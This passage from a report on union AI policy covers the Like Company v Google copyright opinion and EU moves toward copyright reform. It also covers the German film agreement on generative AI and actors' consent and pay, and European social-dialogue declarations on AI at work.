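After the code, creators shifted their hopes from the AI Act to copyright reform. In March 2026 the European Parliament called existing law insufficient in a resolution. In November the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, received advice in its first case on generative AI.

The case began when Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, sued Google because the Gemini chatbot had used its articles, including a story about bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, distinguishes training a model from looking up web pages to answer a question. Answers based on such lookups can infringe the press publishers' right, which the 2019 directive created to cover online uses of their publications. *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), by the copyright scholar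 João Pedro Quintais on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, sets out the proposed test, under which an article's form of expression must be so systematically recognisable in answers to related questions that users no longer need the original.

Under this test, a chatbot could report the rent figures that the freelance journalist had collected, because nobody owns facts, but it could not routinely reproduce so much of the report's wording that readers had no reason to visit the newspaper. Reuters' *Setback for Google* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for the company, though the court need not follow it. Journalists would benefit indirectly, since the right belongs to the publisher. The directive entitles them to an appropriate share of the revenue, which German law sets at no less than a third.

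The opinion is less favourable to creators on training. Szpunar advises the court not to answer the questions about it, because nothing shows that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, but he still offers provisional views. In the headings of his analysis, he treats training as copying, which favours the creators, but he also states that the three-step test does not call for a different reading of the mining exception and that there is no unreasonable prejudice to rightsholders. The thirteen organisations had argued the opposite in April 2024. If the court eventually agreed with him, ver.di would need new legislation to get its opt-in.

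Pressure for legislation was growing in the same month. On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven governments backed a German initiative. By the culture ministers' meeting in Brussels on 20 November, fifteen did, including France, Poland and Spain, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026). They asked the Commission to propose legislation as soon as possible, with appropriate payment for creators and rightsholders. Germany's culture minister, Wolfram Weimer, also wanted more transparency about training data and better enforcement, while leaving AI companies lawful access to protected content. The European collecting societies' association GESAC, which had signed both of the broad coalition's statements in 2025, welcomed the move as an "important signal", according to Schlinger's *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß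 als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung* (2026). On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries, again on Germany's initiative, had called for a copyright reform requiring AI companies to pay creators.

In its reply to a Commission consultation on copyright, the German government proposes that AI providers pay when their systems generate texts, music or videos in the EU that compete with human works. Cornelißen (2026) explains the reasoning in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*. Authors who sue over training must prove that a company used their work, and they can usually do this only if the work is recognisable in the model's output. The company may also have trained its model outside the EU. A charge on output would avoid both difficulties, because it would not depend on recognising a particular work, and EU law governs what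 happens in the EU.

The proposal resembles ver.di's idea of a payment modelled on the device levy, and the thirteen organisations' 2024 demand for a share in AI-generated content. From ver.di's point of view, its weakness is that authors would be paid without having consented to the use. Once a government has secured such a charge, it may see less need for an opt-in, and AI companies could argue that they have already paid for the use.

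On 1 December 2026 a European Parliament committee adopted recommendations for an EU strategy on AI in the cultural and creative industries, with 21 votes in favour and three abstentions. The recommendations would put human creativity first, according to *Europaparlament will KI-Strategie der EU auf menschliche Kreativität ausrichten* (Schlinger, 2026). They do not bind the Commission, which has announced its strategy for early 2027. *Eckpunktepapier Fortschrittsagenda Kultur + KI*, a draft from the office of the culture minister (Kulturstaatsminister), outlines a common position that Germany's federal and state governments are preparing. The draft covers the arts and film but deliberately leaves out the media, so the position could represent ver.di's artists and film crews in Brussels, but not its journalists.

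## AI at work: the German film agreement and talks with employers

In February 2025, ver.di settled part of its AI programme in Berlin when it and the actors' union BFFS agreed rules on generative AI with Produktionsallianz, an association of about 375 German film and television producers. Creators' organisations in Brussels were fighting over the code of practice at the time. None of ver.di's other AI work has a better documented path to a European audience, because ver.di negotiated the text itself and UNI Global Union then publicised it.

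### From a refused moratorium to an annex

The talks began in October 2023. That December the unions proposed that producers refrain from using generative AI to replace actors while the parties worked out detailed rules. Replacing actors this way would also reduce film crews' shooting days. The producers refused in the fourth round, on 15 January 2024, and offered only to negotiate, according to a ver.di bulletin to members (2024). They also wanted to cut all agreed fees by 10% that year, arguing that this would protect jobs while commissions were falling.

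BFFS did not want to keep generative AI out of film, and thought doing so was impossible. In *Mit uns*, a mid-2024 article on the union's aims, Schafmeister wrote that AI should not do away with creative people, and ruled out a separate deal for actors that ignored everyone else on a film set.

On 12 October 2024 the three parties concluded a new general agreement for film workers. It covers more than 25,000 freelancers, according to UNI Global Union's *Ver.di landmark agreement ‘greatest progress for film workers in decades’* (2024). Talks on AI were still going on, and the rules followed four months later as an annex, which took effect on 1 March 2025 with a first term until 30 June 2026.

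Both sides welcomed the agreement, for different reasons. In Produktionsallianz's *Der KI-Tarifvertrag für die Film- und Fernsehbranche* (2025), the producers' negotiator said the producers had averted a moratorium and gained legal certainty, and the association's chief executive welcomed the room for cheaper production. Christoph Schmitz-Dethlefsen of ver.di's national executive board listed protections, co-determination, transparency and payment, but conceded that the parties had not dealt with every consequence of AI.

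### Consent, disclosure and pay

*From Hollywood to Germany* (Stuetzle and Bischoff, 2025), a two-part comparison with the agreement of the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA, identifies four uses of generative AI that the annex covers. The annex does not apply to conventional digital effects.

| Use of generative AI | Example | When the actor must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Digital modification | A recorded actor looks older or speaks in a different voice | For any material change, in writing, though an email is enough |
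| Digital replica | An imitation of the actor appears in a scene shot without them | Always, unless the actor is unable to perform and the replica does not go significantly beyond the contracted work |
| Partial digital embodiment | The actor's face appears on a stunt double | As for a replica |
| Artificial performer | A figure blended from recordings of several actors | Only if people who know an actor would recognise them in it |

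Producers do not need consent for routine post-production, such as correcting colours or removing noise, or for adapting a performance for dubbing. They also do not need it for uses the law already permits, for instance under the copyright exceptions for quotation and pastiche. In dangerous scenes, actors may not refuse a replica or a face transfer if doing so would be contrary to good faith.

Lawyers differ on what form consent must take. Taylor Wessing's *The rise of generative AI in film productions* reports that consent to any replica must be specific and in writing. According to Stuetzle and Bischoff, written consent is required only when a producer reuses a replica in another production, and consent for the original film can be part of the ordinary acting contract. If they are right, an actor who wants the role may find the consent clause already in the contract and hesitate to strike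 it out.

Producers must also be open about using generative AI on an actor's performance, according to UNI Global Union's *First collective agreement on the use of AI* (2025). Consent to a modification has to be specific, so the actor at least learns which change the producer is planning.

Pay depends on "fictitious shooting days", the days the actor would have needed to play the scenes in person. The producer estimates them in good faith, using objective criteria such as the length of the scene in the script. No separate fee is due if the actor's existing pay covers roughly that much work, or if the actor appears in the same scene anyway. Days spent in a studio recording an actor's body for a replica count as real shooting days.

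### A detective with a broken ankle

In a hypothetical example, an actor is hired to play the detective in a television crime film for ten shooting days at €1,500 a day. Before filming begins, the producer sends the actor to a studio for a day to record their face and movements. The actor earns another €1,500 for that day.

For a car chase, the producer puts the actor's face on a stunt double. The actor cannot reasonably object, because the scene is dangerous, and receives no extra fee if they also appear in the scene. After the eighth day of filming, the actor breaks an ankle. The producer may use a replica as the detective in the remaining scenes without further consent, because the actor cannot perform and the scenes were part of the contract. The producer owes no separate fee for the replica.

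During editing, the producer decides to add a subplot that would have taken three more days to shoot. This goes well beyond the contracted work, so the producer needs the actor's consent and owes the actor €4,500 for three fictitious shooting days. Producers would rather base the fee on how long audiences see or hear the replica in the finished film. A scene that takes a day to shoot but lasts a few seconds on screen would then earn the actor much less. The parties have agreed to keep the method under review.

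The subplot is a flashback, and the producer makes the detective look twenty years younger. It is less clear whether this needs the actor's written consent. A material change of age does, but a change that stays substantially faithful to the script does not, and this script calls for a younger detective. Stuetzle and Bischoff expect the exception to cover only minor changes, since the agreement is meant to give actors control, so a careful producer would ask for consent. The producer does not need consent to match the actor's lips to French dialogue.

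If the producer later wants to use the replica in a different film, the producer needs a separate agreement, signed by the actor, that names the production and the role and provides separate pay. As a rule, the producer must also hire the actor for the new film, unless the actor is ill, has other commitments, has died or has individually agreed on compensation. An actor's consent to such later uses remains valid after death, but the producer must ask the heirs for consent to any use it did not cover.

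### Gaps for crews and for training

Camera operators, make-up artists and lighting technicians also earn their money on shooting days. When a replica performs for three fictitious days, only the actor is paid. The annex protects only actors, although BFFS had rejected a solution for actors alone and the moratorium that the unions proposed in December 2023 would have temporarily protected crews too. This is a serious gap for ver.di, which negotiated for all film workers. The unions planned to use the annex as a basis for negotiations on crews, beginning with a joint study of AI's effects behind the camera.

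The annex also barely addresses AI training. Stuetzle and Bischoff found only one reference to material going into a model, a remark that motion capture data "can also be fed into a generative AI process". ver.di's opt-in for training therefore made no progress here. BFFS had doubted whether producers were the right people to negotiate with about the inner workings of AI, and it wanted lawmakers to deal with artificial performers because nobody can check whose features went into them. Produktionsallianz's chief executive, Björn Böhning, instead concluded from the talks that the industry does better to find its own solutions than to wait for politicians.

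German law already gives actors strong rights over their performances, image and voice, so Stuetzle and Bischoff see the annex mainly as a standard way of applying those rights. It adds definitions, exceptions and a method of calculating pay, but only for companies and actors bound by the agreement. Other productions can write the annex into their contracts, but *AI-related provisions in Cast- and Crew Agreements* (2026), by the law firm SKW Schwarz, warns that it is unsettled whether they can legally adopt it without the rest of the film agreement. The firm published this advice in July 2026, just after the annex's first term had ended, and still treated the annex as part of the film agreement, but did not mention a renewal.

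### How far the agreement travelled

UNI Global Union presented the annex to its affiliates as "groundbreaking" and named ver.di before BFFS. Its summary made the rules sound stricter than they are. According to UNI, producers cannot use replicas beyond the original project, but both law firms say this is allowed with further consent and pay. A foreign union relying on the summary might believe that the German unions had won a ban on such use.

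At least one later agreement, a supplement with Netflix on AI and film acting (BFFS, 2025), expressly leaves the annex's rules unaffected. The supplement lets Netflix digitally edit recorded performances at its own discretion, subject to conditions. The annex therefore has some influence on a very large foreign company, though only within the German film industry.

The clearest European citation of the agreement is in Visionary Analytics' *Shaping GenAI for a Sustainable and Fair Services Economy* (2026), a study for UNI Europa and three employers' associations. It names the "BFFS/ver.di agreement" as an example of enforceable rules on consent and pay, and praises the regular reviews, which let the parties adapt to new technology. It dates the agreement to 2024, presumably because the annex belongs to the film agreement of that October. The employers' associations commissioned the study but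 have not undertaken to copy the agreement.

Similar clauses in other countries would not prove German influence either. SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and fictitious shooting days in 2023, after a four-month strike, and Stuetzle and Bischoff find the main compromises from that deal reflected in the German agreement. Schmitz-Dethlefsen also credited the American unions. Taylor Wessing mentions discussions in Canada, France and the United Kingdom, where negotiators could have taken the same ideas directly from Hollywood. Ver.di's negotiator presented the German agreement to European journalists' unions in Copenhagen in November 2025. A later journalists' agreement that cited the German one would be better evidence of influence, but none is known.

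### What European social dialogue can bind

A German collective agreement has no direct counterpart at EU level, where European federations of unions and employers meet in social dialogue committees for individual sectors. For example, UNI Europa's *Media, Entertainment & Arts* lists meetings for live performance and the audiovisual industry in June 2025. ver.di can put its views forward in these committees through UNI MEI, and the dju through the EFJ.

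The EU treaties also give the two sides a role in making law. Before the Commission proposes legislation on social policy, it must consult them twice, first on the possible direction of EU action and then on the content of the proposal. They can respond by negotiating an agreement, normally within nine months. Their national members can then carry it out through their usual procedures, as with the 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation between the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and the main employers' organisations. Alternatively, the two sides can ask the Commission to put the agreement to the Council, which can make it binding across the EU, but the Commission may decline the request.

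This lawmaking procedure can't cover pay, because the treaty excludes pay from the EU's powers over social policy. The two sides could probably use it to turn rules on informing staff about AI into EU law, but they are unlikely to be able to do the same with the German formula for fictitious shooting days. To get that formula, unions in other countries would have to bargain with their own producers.

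Most committees produce something weaker than an agreement, such as a joint declaration or guidelines, which do not bind individual employers. A works council in Frankfurt could quote a declaration to a bank's management but could not sue the bank for ignoring it.

### Declarations for banks and telecoms

UNI Europa's main joint texts on AI concern industries in which ver.di also has members. In May 2024, its finance section and three European banking associations issued a declaration on AI and employment. According to Visionary Analytics, the signatories called for continuous social dialogue, transparency when banks use AI in personnel matters, limits on surveillance, and training during working hours. They also promised a full evaluation by 2026. UNI Europa and Connect Europe, the association of large telecoms operators, updated their own declaration in November 2025. It covers newer systems,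 including AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves, and keeps the principle that humans remain in command.

That principle resembles ver.di's demand that a human always make the important decisions, for example about personnel. But ver.di's chair made the demand a year after the telecoms declaration, and the idea was already in the 2020 framework agreement. ver.di is linked to both declarations only by membership, and there is no record that it helped to draft either.

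UNI Europa's demands go further than the agreements employers have signed. In a 2024 report on collective bargaining, written with the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, it called for workers to have the right to contest automated decisions, access to independent data experts and full information about AI's effects. Only about 20% of the unions surveyed had an agreement that dealt with AI, which gives UNI a reason to publicise the few that exist, including ver.di's.

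The ETUC, to which UNI Europa belongs, wants much of this in law. In 2025 it demanded enforceable limits on AI surveillance at work, a ban on processing psychological data, and rules placing the burden of proof on companies. It also condemned the Commission's decision to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Visionary Analytics attributes the withdrawal to disagreement among those affected, including complaints that EU digital rules were too complex and burdensome.

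Telecoms employers and unions disagree about what a reform of the sector's rules should achieve. The operators want simpler, more uniform rules that encourage investment. In its 2024 response to a Commission white paper on digital networks, UNI Europa's telecoms section wanted such incentives tied to measures that protect jobs and train workers. The joint declaration does not settle this dispute.

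### A study commissioned by both sides

The Visionary Analytics study is part of an EU-funded project led by UNI Europa, Connect Europe, the European Banking Federation and ACT, which represents commercial broadcasters. It uses published literature, interviews and case studies to examine generative AI in three sectors across the EU. It estimates that the audiovisual sector employs over a million people, banking about 2.6 million and telecoms over 1.3 million. One aim was to identify options for social dialogue that would limit harm to workers while preserving the benefits. These methods can show what companies are trying and what worries people, but they cannot measure how many jobs AI has eliminated.

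The researchers cite a Morgan Stanley estimate that generative AI could cut costs by 10% across the media industry and by up to 30% in film and television, but they treat such figures as uncertain. The consultancy Deloitte expected large American studios to spend less than 3% of their production budgets on AI for creating content, but to shift about 7% of operating spending to AI tools for work such as planning, translation and marketing. If those forecasts are right, AI would first affect translators and office staff more than actors, who have the most detailed agreement.

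One case study covers FrameGen, a program that repairs damaged films by comparing the frames on either side of a gap and generating the missing ones. This makes restoration much faster, but archivists worry that it could remove an old film's authentic flaws. The researchers present FrameGen as AI supporting skilled workers, and human experts remain involved throughout. However, restoration is an easy case for that argument, because archives have far more decaying film than their staff can repair by hand.

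The study's technical judgments have dated quickly. Its conclusion that AI could not independently produce films or programmes of human quality rests largely on interviews from July 2025 and a study from November 2024. Some of its sources argued that AI never would, because it could not move audiences emotionally. Such judgments are a weak basis for an agreement meant to last several years, which is a good argument for the six-monthly reviews in the German annex.

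Joint sponsorship also seems to have softened the study's language. In April 2024, UNI MEI and twelve other organisations attacked the use of the text and data mining exception for generative AI. The study cites their statement as evidence that "some stakeholders have expressed differing views" on how to implement the AI Act. Its disclaimer attributes all opinions to the authors alone, so its conclusions do not commit UNI Europa or the employers, let alone ver.di.

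### What journalists told their unions

The EFJ, FIA, FIM and UNI MEI examined AI from the workers' side in "Atypical Work IV", a project that the Commission also funded. According to the EFJ's summary, journalists generally see AI as an opportunity, but they have ethical concerns and want more training and workshops. The EFJ's delegates were more critical in Prishtina in 2024, when they warned of job cuts and uniform news. The two views are compatible, since a journalist may like a transcription tool and still distrust a publisher's plans for it.

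The summary omits how many journalists took part and how the partners chose them, so the results cannot be generalised to all European journalists. If the unions recruited mainly among their own members, the study would miss many non-members, including freelances who have lost work to AI and left the profession. It also has no separate results for Germany. ver.di has asked employers for AI training since its 2023 leaflet, and it can quote the study as a European source whether or not any dju members took part.
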